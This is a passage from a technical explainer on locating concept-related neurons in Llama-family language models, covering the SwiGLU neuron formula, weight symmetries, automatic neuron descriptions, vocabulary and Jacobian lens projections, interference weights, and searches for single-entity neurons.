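# Locating concept-related groups of weights in Llama-family language models

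## What is a group of weights in a Llama model, and when does it belong to a concept?

Llama is Meta's family of large language models. The models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make them work. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller members of the family and a common research subject, has about eight billion weights, and no engineer assigned a role to any of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal steps produce its behaviour, nevertheless report small sets of weights that seem to be related to presidents, actors, cities or occupations.

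The phrases "a set of weights" and "belongs to a concept" can each mean several things, so reports that use them are easy to misread. Knowing how the model computes resolves most of the ambiguity in the first phrase and some in the second.

### One token through a layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3 as a standard Transformer that differs little from Llama 2, so one description covers both.

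The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later part of the model adds something. The model has 32 layers, and each layer adds twice. The step from one layer to the next is a plain sum, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set it out:

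residual stream after layer i = residual stream after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. In "The capital of Ireland is", the last token's vector contains no information about Ireland until attention copies it from the earlier word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the finished residual stream with one stored vector for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sum is large when the vectors point the same way. These sums are the output scores, or logits, and a final function turns them into probabilities.

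Most of the claims about concepts concern the MLP.

### The neuron

In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B the MLP consists of 14,336 neurons working side by side. A neuron has three vectors of weights, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an up vector u and an output vector d. Let x be the token's residual stream after the model has rescaled it to a standard size. The neuron computes one number, its activation,

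a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a·d, the output vector scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. That is all a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe g and u as reading weights, which detect directions in the residual stream, while d is the direction that the neuron writes. They found that in many neurons g and u are nearly at right angles and yet seem to stand for the same concept, as though the neuron checked for it twice.

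SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function z/(1 + e^−z). For large positive z it is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to zero, so a strongly negative g·x nearly switches the neuron off. For moderately negative z, it dips to about −0.28.

An activation in Llama can be negative because it is the product of two factors, SiLU(g·x) and u·x, each of which can be positive or negative. If g·x = 3 and u·x = −2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts its output vector. If g·x = −1 and u·x = −2, both factors are negative, so the activation is weakly positive, about 0.54.

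A neuron's effect depends on the signs of both its gate and its up factor. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with the same kind of MLP, whose output vector lies close to the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the up factor negative, so the neuron pushed "again" down. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.3% of cases both factors were negative, and the strongest of these occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". A researcher who looked only at the neuron's largest activations would have missed the cases that explain its behavior. A positive sign has no meaning by itself, because reversing the signs of both u and d leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

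In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested this design, SwiGLU, along with several other gated MLPs. They have three weight matrices instead of the older MLP's two, and at equal size they predicted missing text slightly better. Shazeer offered no explanation for the result, crediting it to "divine benevolence", and nobody adopted SwiGLU to make models readable.

### How many neurons, and how large a share of the model

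The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, which makes 12,288 weights per neuron and 5.64 billion across all of them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 8.03 billion weights for the whole model, so the neurons hold 70% of them. Attention uses about 17%, and the vectors that represent the vocabulary at the model's input and output make up the remaining 13%. A set of a hundred neurons, which would be large for a single concept, has 1.2 million weights, or 0.015% of the model.

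*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead counts each column of each MLP matrix as a neuron. This gives 835,584 neurons for Llama-2-7B, compared with 352,256 hidden units, and would give 1,048,576 for Llama-3.1-8B. The rule counts each hidden unit twice, once for its gate value and once for its up value, although setting either to zero switches off the whole unit. It also counts each of the 4,096 numbers in a layer's MLP output as a neuron, although every hidden unit in the layer contributes to each of them. The "top 3,000 neurons" in a paper that uses this rule are therefore not equivalent to 3,000 hidden units, and percentages based on the two counts are not directly comparable.

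### Why a cluster is never a patch

A Llama MLP has no regions like the areas of the brain, although people tend to picture a concept's weights that way. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping neurons 12 and 9,000, with the gate, up and output vectors of each moved together, does not change the model's output for any input.

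Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders. We replace the gate matrix G with PG, the up matrix U with PU, and the down projection D, whose columns are the output vectors, with DPᵀ. The hidden activations come out in the new order, and Pᵀ restores the original order before they reach the residual stream. This works because SiLU acts on each neuron separately, and reordering commutes with any elementwise function, as *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) shows for MLPs in general. A layer of 14,336 neurons has 14,336! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 53,000 digits, and training arrives at one of them by chance.

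Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, applied this symmetry to Llama 3.1. To transfer reasoning skill from one descendant of the model to another, Tulu 3, they first reordered Tulu 3's neurons and rotated and rescaled parts of its attention to match the other model, then added the difference in weights. The transfer raised Tulu 3's average on six mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 29.3% to 63.3% without matching, and to 64.4% at best with it. The small gap suggests that models descended from one parent keep roughly the same neuron numbering, so a neuron found in a base model probably has the same position in the chat version. Two models trained separately from scratch have no such correspondence.

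Multiplying a neuron's up vector by any nonzero number and dividing its output vector by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). A large weight therefore doesn't show that a neuron is important, and anyone comparing up or output vectors across neurons has to compare their directions.

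Rotating the hidden layer, so that each new unit is a mixture of old neurons, would change what the model computes, because SiLU would then act on the mixtures. Li and Shen show that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the model computes, provided that the neighbouring weights first absorb the scaling factors of the normalisation step and one compensates for the rotation everywhere else. Arora and colleagues therefore call the MLP activations a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture marks out these axes. This makes a neuron a natural unit to examine, though it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

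So a "cluster" of weights for presidents has to be defined by something other than position. Neurons can be grouped by whether they respond to the same texts, whether their weight vectors point in similar directions, or whether removing them damages the same answers. The neurons in a group may sit in different layers, and the three criteria may select different neurons.

### What "these weights are about presidents" can mean

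The sentence can mean three different things. The neurons may activate strongly when the text is about a president. Their output vectors may push the residual stream towards the idea of a president or towards words associated with it. Or the model may answer questions about presidents worse without these neurons. Each claim requires its own evidence, and three early studies, all on models older than Llama, showed how to collect it.

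To test the first claim, researchers record activations over many texts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table, in which each neuron has a key and a value. The key is the neuron's reading vector, which matches certain patterns in the text, and the value is its output vector, which makes certain next tokens more likely. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, with examples including fragments about television shows and fragments ending in a time range. A neuron that responds to several unrelated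 things is called polysemantic, and researchers still disagree about how many neurons fit that description.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. This hypothesis led much of the field to study learned features instead of single neurons. Learned features are directions in activation space that a second network extracts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue for a return to neurons, based on evidence from the model Qwen3.6.

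A list of the texts that most activate a neuron is weak evidence of what it responds to, because the list can leave out other kinds of text that activate the neuron almost as much. To show that neurons respond to presidents in particular, one also needs to show that they activate more weakly on texts about senators, kings and football managers.

Checking the second claim requires looking at the output vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) multiplies them by the vocabulary vectors that the model uses for its final scores, which ranks the words each neuron promotes. Annotators then read the top 30 words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one neuron's list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The annotators could tie 37% of top words to some concept, against 16% for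 random vectors of similar size; in the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. The random baseline is needed because people find themes even in arbitrary word lists. The method also assumes that a vector in an early layer already uses the coordinates of the final one, which is doubtful, so an unreadable list doesn't prove that a neuron writes nothing meaningful.

The text that activates a neuron often differs from the text the neuron promotes. The 2020 study checked whether the token each neuron most promoted was the one that actually followed in the text that activated it most strongly. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still leaves out most neurons. In their 2025 study of twelve models, four of them from the Llama family, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's up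 vector with its output vector. The typical similarity was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones, where neurons tend to remove the direction they detect. A late neuron that is highly active on the word "president" may therefore be making "president" less likely.

A single neuron's contribution also does not usually determine the output. In the Wikipedia model, hundreds of neurons per layer were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction did not match the top prediction of any neuron in it.

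Testing the third claim requires intervention. Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measuring what the model loses. Arora and colleagues use the average for their main tests, since zero may be a value that the rest of the network rarely receives. Injection means setting the neuron to a chosen activation and measuring what the model gains. In the GPT-2 work, raising the activations of just ten neurons cut the toxicity of the generated text by almost half. Injection shows what a neuron can cause, but ablation is needed to test whether the model relies on that neuron in ordinary use.

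Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, ran the ablation test on single facts. They used BERT, a small Google model that fills in blanks and has 36,864 neurons. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to that activation at each step. They kept the neurons with high totals that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

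As a control, Dai and colleagues repeated the selection with a simpler criterion, the size of a neuron's activation on the prompt. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5%, so the answer hardly depended on them. They were active on nearly all texts, with an average activation of 2.47 on texts that stated the fact and 2.24 on random texts.

The 29% is a relative fall in probability, so most of the original probability remains. It does not establish that the knowledge is stored in these neurons, although the term "knowledge neuron" suggests that it is. If ablating neurons makes the answers worse, the neurons may have been doing general work, such as tracking the grammar of the question. Checking for this requires testing unrelated questions and removing random neurons for comparison, as Liu and colleagues do in Llama 2. If ablation changes nothing, other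 neurons may have compensated.

### Why Llama

These procedures involve reading activations, multiplying output vectors by the vocabulary matrix and overwriting values during computation, none of which is possible through a service that returns only text. Llama is convenient to study because its weights are open. Its design is also now common. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists SwiGLU as a standard component of Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. The same neuron formula applies to all of these models, but findings about particular neurons in one model do not apply to the others.

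Meta releases Llama's weights but not its training text. Gerstner and Schütze built their 2026 neuron browser on OLMo partly because that model's training data is public. A researcher who finds a Llama neuron for one president and none for another cannot look up how often each name occurred in training.

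## How can one tell which concept a neuron goes with?

Researchers look for a neuron's concept in both its input and its output. For the input, they run the model over millions of texts, collect the passages on which the neuron is most active, and describe what those passages have in common. For the output, they translate the neuron's output vector into words, which requires only the weights. The two procedures can give different answers for the same neuron.

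### Collecting the passages that activate a neuron

A public dataset from 2024 covers all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron, it contains 32 passages on which the neuron was highly active, drawn from four million stretches of educational web text. Running that text through the model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each passage is 64 tokens long, with the activating token in the middle. Llama processes text from left to right, so only the middle token and those before it can have caused the activation. The later tokens still help a reader, because they show what the model had to predict next.

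Some neurons in the low layers responded to a single word or piece of a word. In higher layers, the themes were more abstract. One neuron in layer 15 was active where the text describes removing something to relieve a bad situation, and one in layer 24 was active where the text discusses intelligent, successful people. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

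The layer-24 neuron's thirty-two passages about brilliant and successful people would look much the same if the neuron tracked praise, or the style of short biographies. Telling these apart requires passages that have one property without the others, such as praise for a recipe or a biography of someone unsuccessful. The dataset also keeps only the highest activations, so it omits passages on which a neuron's activation is strongly negative.

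### Describing every neuron automatically

With 32 passages for each of 458,752 neurons, there are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to read them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. From a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages, they collected the passages where each neuron's activation was most positive and, separately, those where it was most negative. The two sets are sometimes related. For example, one neuron was most negative on places in the American Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on passages with phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

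The team trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as an explainer model. It read 10 to 20 passages with the activating tokens highlighted and wrote a description, and it did this 25 times for each neuron and sign. To choose the best of the 25, the team needed a way to score descriptions.

The score measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. A third model, the simulator, receives the description and a passage without highlighting, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations over 20 new passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, the score is 1. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.

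Neuron 8,883 in layer 31 shows why the choice among candidate descriptions matters. Its top passages include an English notice to shareholders, a Russian answer about data sets and an Italian text on dark matter. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about particular capital letters scored 0.28. The highest score, 0.86, went to a list of word fragments: "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". The neuron seems to respond to a sequence of letters across languages and alphabets, but a reader who saw only the "stab" in "stable" could easily have thought it responded to a concept.

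For comparison, one of the paper's authors spent six hours describing 100 random neurons by hand and could revise each description after seeing its score. On new passages, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, because the simulator was trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. When a larger Llama model with no training for the task was used as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human had about three.

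A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to about 37% of the variation in activation, which is respectable for a one-sentence description, but the test is fairly easy. Most of the passages strongly activate the neuron, and the random ones rarely relate closely to the described theme. A description such as "US presidents" could score well even if the neuron also responds to prime ministers, because five random web passages will probably mention neither. When people began using the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. They concluded that a good scoring method should also include related passages on which the neuron should be inactive.

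The average score also varied with depth, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two, the distribution of scores had two separate peaks, which suggests that one group of neurons is easy to describe and another is not. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

Researchers still use automatic labelling, but now often apply it to learned features instead of neurons. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) label features of Anthropic's Claude models this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and they count the need for this extra step as a drawback of learned features. For neurons, the main correction concerns signs. The 2024 descriptions separate positive activations from negative ones, but not the two combinations of gate and up signs that can produce each. Activations with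 a negative gate are usually small and rarely reach either list of top passages, so the descriptions mostly cover activations with a positive gate. Gerstner and Schütze's 2026 neuron browser lists all four combinations separately.

### Translating a vector into words

Researchers interpret a neuron from its output using the projection that Geva and colleagues applied to GPT-2. If d is the neuron's output vector and w is a word's vocabulary vector, then w·d is how much the neuron would raise the word's score, per unit of activation, if d reached the end of the model unchanged. When words are ranked by w·d in Llama, the bottom of the list matters as much as the top, because a neuron with a negative activation promotes the words at the bottom.

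The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this vocabulary projection and gives the example of a neuron that promotes "press", "news" and "media". It recommends treating such a list of words as an approximation, because the projection shows only what the final layer could decode directly.

Every vector has a top word, even a meaningless vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. If one compares a random vector with 128,256 word vectors that point in unrelated directions, the best match will have a cosine of about 0.07 by chance. A neuron's top word is therefore evidence of its concept only if the cosine is clearly higher than 0.07, or if the next words on the list belong to the same theme, as in "press, news, media".

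Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, used the same projection on Llama 3.1 8B but applied it to the up vectors. The resulting words describe a direction that the neuron detects and don't directly describe what it writes. The idea came from earlier work on removing concepts from a model by editing its weights. Projecting every up vector in the model took less than 15 minutes, whereas scoring the Transluce descriptions took 2,891 GPU hours.

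The neurons Davies found include number 1,442 in layer 26, whose top word is "dog", and number 313 in layer 32, whose top word is "California". Davies then tested these two by injection, which means forcing a neuron to a fixed value, and in both cases the probability of the neuron's word changed. When a user asked the chat version of the model for its favourite animal with the "dog" neuron fixed, the reply was always about dogs.

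The two neurons are good evidence that a word found in the weights can predict what a neuron is able to cause, but they are only two of 458,752. Davies doesn't report how many neurons decode to a clear concept, overall or by layer, so the study doesn't show whether "dog" is typical.

Davies also compared the base model with the chat version and found that 75.4% of neurons kept the same top word. This is useful for applying one version's labels to the other. It is weaker evidence that the labels are meaningful, because a random vector would also keep its top word if the chat training barely changed it.

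### The "California" neuron, read from both ends

When Davies used injection to force the "California" neuron to a negative value, "California" became more likely. Davies calls this curious but doesn't explain it. The neuron formula from the previous section provides a possible explanation.

The neuron's up vector u points towards "California", so u·x is large and positive when the residual stream already points that way. Suppose the gate factor is positive, as it usually is when a neuron has a large effect. Forcing the neuron negative then makes it subtract its output vector d. If subtracting d makes "California" more likely, d must point away from "California", relative to the other likely words. Layer 32 is the last layer, so no later layer could have reversed the effect.

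On this account, the neuron detects that the model is becoming likely to output "California" and makes that output less likely. A researcher who projects the up vector would label it a California neuron, while one who projects the output vector would find "California" near the bottom of the list. Each result would be correct for the vector projected. Gerstner and Schütze's comparison of twelve models showed that this combination of vectors is also common in last layers.

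Another possible explanation is that Davies's intervention fixed only the up factor and the gate happened to be negative. The two negative signs would then cancel and the neuron would add its output vector, which would have to point towards "California". This is less likely, because a negative gate has a magnitude of at most 0.28, so the effect would be weak unless the forced value was very large. Projecting d and checking the sign of the gate would show which explanation is correct.

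This late in the model, the residual stream mostly represents the next word, so an up vector that matches the output word "California" probably detects that the model is about to write "California". The text before the neuron's strongest activations may therefore not contain the word, and might end with "Los Angeles," or "Silicon Valley," instead. Someone labelling the neuron from that text would probably write "places on the American West Coast", which is a third answer for the same neuron.

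Reading the up vector alone can also mislead because its sign is arbitrary. Reversing both u and d leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so training could equally well have produced a copy of this neuron with "California" last on the up vector's list instead of first. A search that looks only at the top words would miss that copy. Reversing both vectors doesn't change whether they agree in sign, so comparing them is more informative than reading either one alone.

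### The J-lens

Direct projection makes most sense in the last layer, where a neuron's output goes directly into the final scores. But six more layers process the output of the "dog" neuron in layer 26, and attention may carry that output to later tokens. In layer 5, a neuron's output vector may be in a form that only the next few layers can use, in which case comparing it with the vocabulary wouldn't show which concept the neuron goes with.

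Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a correction in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the assumption that nothing happens on the way with a measurement of what happens on average:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t. Call the residual stream there h.
2. Work out how a tiny change in h would change the residual stream at the end of the model, at position t and at every later position. For tiny changes the relation is linear, so a table of numbers describes it completely. This table is the Jacobian. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of h.
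3. Average these tables over all pairs of positions and over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, J.
4. To read a vector from layer ℓ, multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model does before its final step, and compare it with the vocabulary vectors.

In their notation, with W for the matrix of vocabulary vectors:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

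Direct projection is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. J can also be applied to a neuron's output vector d, and W·J·d then ranks the words that the neuron tends to make more likely, now or later in the text.

A toy example shows how direct projection and the J-lens can give different words for the same neuron. The residual stream has only two numbers, and the vector for "king" is (1, 0) and the vector for "river" is (0, 1). A neuron in a middle layer writes (1, 0), so direct projection gives "king". On average, the later layers multiply the first number by 0.4 and add 1.5 times its original value to the second. This turns the neuron's output into (0.4, 1.5), so the J-lens gives "river".

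On a single text, the Jacobian mixes a vector's general tendency to bring up a word with effects specific to that text. The averaging in step 3 removes most of the text-specific effects. But because the lens is an average, it can be wrong about what a neuron does in a particular sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they give depth as a percentage of the model's layers. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". As depth increased, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Direct projection also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens, an older correction, uses a map for each layer that is trained to match the model's final prediction. It listed "red" from 38% depth onwards and ranked "Mars" lower or not at all, because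 its training rewards predicting the answer early. On prompts like this, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other methods. All three methods agree in the last few layers.

### What the J-lens leaves unread

Even the J-lens can't translate most of a model's activity into words. There are more words than dimensions, so one can write any vector as a mixture of word directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25. Within that limit, the word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream at any layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns noise, and its inventors don't know whether those layers contain nothing nameable or the lens fails to read them.

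The readable part of a concept's vector affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for individual concepts and split each into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The readable part made up 6 to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the readable part of the chosen item's vector with that of another item, the other item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength had this effect in 5%.

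Some learned features have a J-lens list that concentrates on a few related words. One such feature promotes "limits" and "Limit" and is active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", so its input and output point to the same idea even though the words differ. At the most favourable depth, only about 15% of features have concentrated lists, excluding those that simply produce the next word. Many of the others do bookkeeping. One is active on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and its J-lens words have nothing to do with citations. For a feature or neuron like this, the passages where it is active are a better guide than its J-lens list.

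Single neurons align only moderately with J-lens directions. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues searched for the most similar direction in a pool that was half J-lens directions and half weight vectors of neurons in adjacent layers. The best match was a J-lens direction for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60 to 65% in the middle layers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The J-lens also has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can only appear as "prompt" and "injection". Similarly, the names of many presidents and actors take several tokens and have no direction of their own. A neuron that promotes such a name might show up only through the name's first token.

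All these percentages come from Claude models. An outside project, *jspace-lenses*, has fitted the J-lens to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 prompts, so anyone can apply it to Llama neurons, but the project's files contain no findings about particular neurons. Results on other open models are mixed. In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) that accompany the Anthropic paper, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of its findings on an open-weight model. In a LessWrong post about two small, old models, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, direct projection beat the J-lens in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The choice of test matters, because Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens is worse than direct projection at predicting the next token through most of the network, but better at finding the intermediate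 concepts. They also leave open whether small models have the structure that the lens reads.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Both projections rank words by the strength of a connection in the weights, but a strong connection may play no part in what the model does. Correcting for depth does not solve this problem. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic examined it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They trained a one-layer Transformer small enough to check connection by connection, with 2.9 million weights, about 1/2,800 as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

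Turner and colleagues studied what they call virtual weights, the strengths of the connections between parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. A virtual weight is the product of what one part writes and what the other reads. The score w·d that a Llama neuron gives to a word is a virtual weight. The tiny model's residual stream has 256 numbers for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the tokens' vectors cannot all be at right angles. Unrelated parts therefore end up connected. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

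Their main example is ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, written in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to an output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that the model had learned to continue "IN" with "utions".

To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it moves the model's output probabilities, in either direction. Its helpfulness is how much worse the model's predictions become, on average, when one removes it. For a connection of strength w that leads to an output word, effectiveness has a simple form:

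effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p · (1 − p)

Here s is the activity of the source, which for an input token is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives the word. If p is close to zero whenever the source is active, the weight has almost no effect, however large it is. For example, while the source is active, a connection of strength 3 to a word with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0045, whereas a connection of strength 1 to a word with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 20 times as much.

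Other paths through the model push "utions" down so far that its strong connection from "IN" hardly matters. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones from the same token, and its small effect is always bad because it takes probability away from words that do occur. When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of strength, "utions" fell down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

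Similar mismatches appeared in the learned features used in place of the model's neurons. One feature is active on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its strongest output connections are to Arabic script. For this feature, the passages that activate it are a better guide than its output weights. In other cases the strongest connections are helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, connects most strongly to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters.

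The model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by about 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing the same share by strength alone raised the loss far more. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the rest were harmful on average, but only slightly, and the total effect of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. In each type of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

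Nobody has made the same measurement for a Llama model, and the proportions could be quite different in a model with 32 layers. Turner and colleagues found that calculating helpfulness for every weight takes a lot of compute even in their single layer, and they don't expect either measure to scale easily to large models. For a Llama neuron that promotes "president", a practical substitute is to check the probability the model assigns to "president" on the passages where the neuron is active. If the word is never a plausible continuation there, it may be at the top of the neuron's list only because of crowding.

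## Is there a neuron for each president, actor or city?

The strongest claim about neurons and concepts is that a single neuron can represent one particular person or place. A neuron for Barack Obama would respond to any mention of him, whatever name the text used, and the model would need it to answer questions about him. Neuroscientists argued about this idea for decades before anyone tested it on language models.

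### Grandmother cells

In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about an imaginary surgeon who erased all of a patient's memories of their mother by removing the one brain cell that coded for her. The surgeon then went looking for "grandmother cells". According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), Lettvin was mocking the idea that a single cell could code for a person, and few of his colleagues took it seriously.

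Recordings from eight epilepsy patients suggest that some neurons in the human brain respond to a particular person or thing. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used the electrodes to record from 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neighbouring ones. One unit fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and barely at pictures of other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In earlier recordings, a unit had responded only to three very different images of Bill Clinton. Of the 132 units that responded to any picture, 51 responded to different views of the same person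 or thing, but only eight responded selectively to both pictures of a person and that person's written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one neuron per person. Each session lasted about half an hour and covered roughly 90 pictures. Finding a neuron's preferred actress in so short a session suggests that the neuron would have responded to other things too. The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes. A year later, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that a neuron in this region responds to between 0.2% and 1% of the things a person recognises. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 things, and each thing would activate about five million neurons.

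Even a neuron that responds to only one picture may not represent a concept. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 also responded to the written name, and the team reserves the term "concept cell" for those.

Language models are easier to study because researchers can check every neuron, so they would find a neuron for Obama even if there were only one. They can also change a neuron and see how that affects the model's answers, whereas recordings like these show only what a neuron responds to.

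### Scoring every neuron for one name

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for what they call entity cells, single neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one named person, place or thing. Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The others are OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of Llama. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. These were 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series.

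For each entity, the team wrote prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The origin of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Neurons differ in how active they usually are, so the team also ran 399 generic prompts and used them to standardise the activations. If a neuron's activations on the generic prompts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an activation a becomes

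z = (a − μ) / σ

so a z of 10 means ten standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. The stability score of a neuron for an entity is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both are taken over the prompts about that entity. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron with a strongly negative activation can win too.

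Here is the score for three invented neurons and two prompts:

| Neuron | z on "The role of …" | z on "The origin of …" | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 404 |

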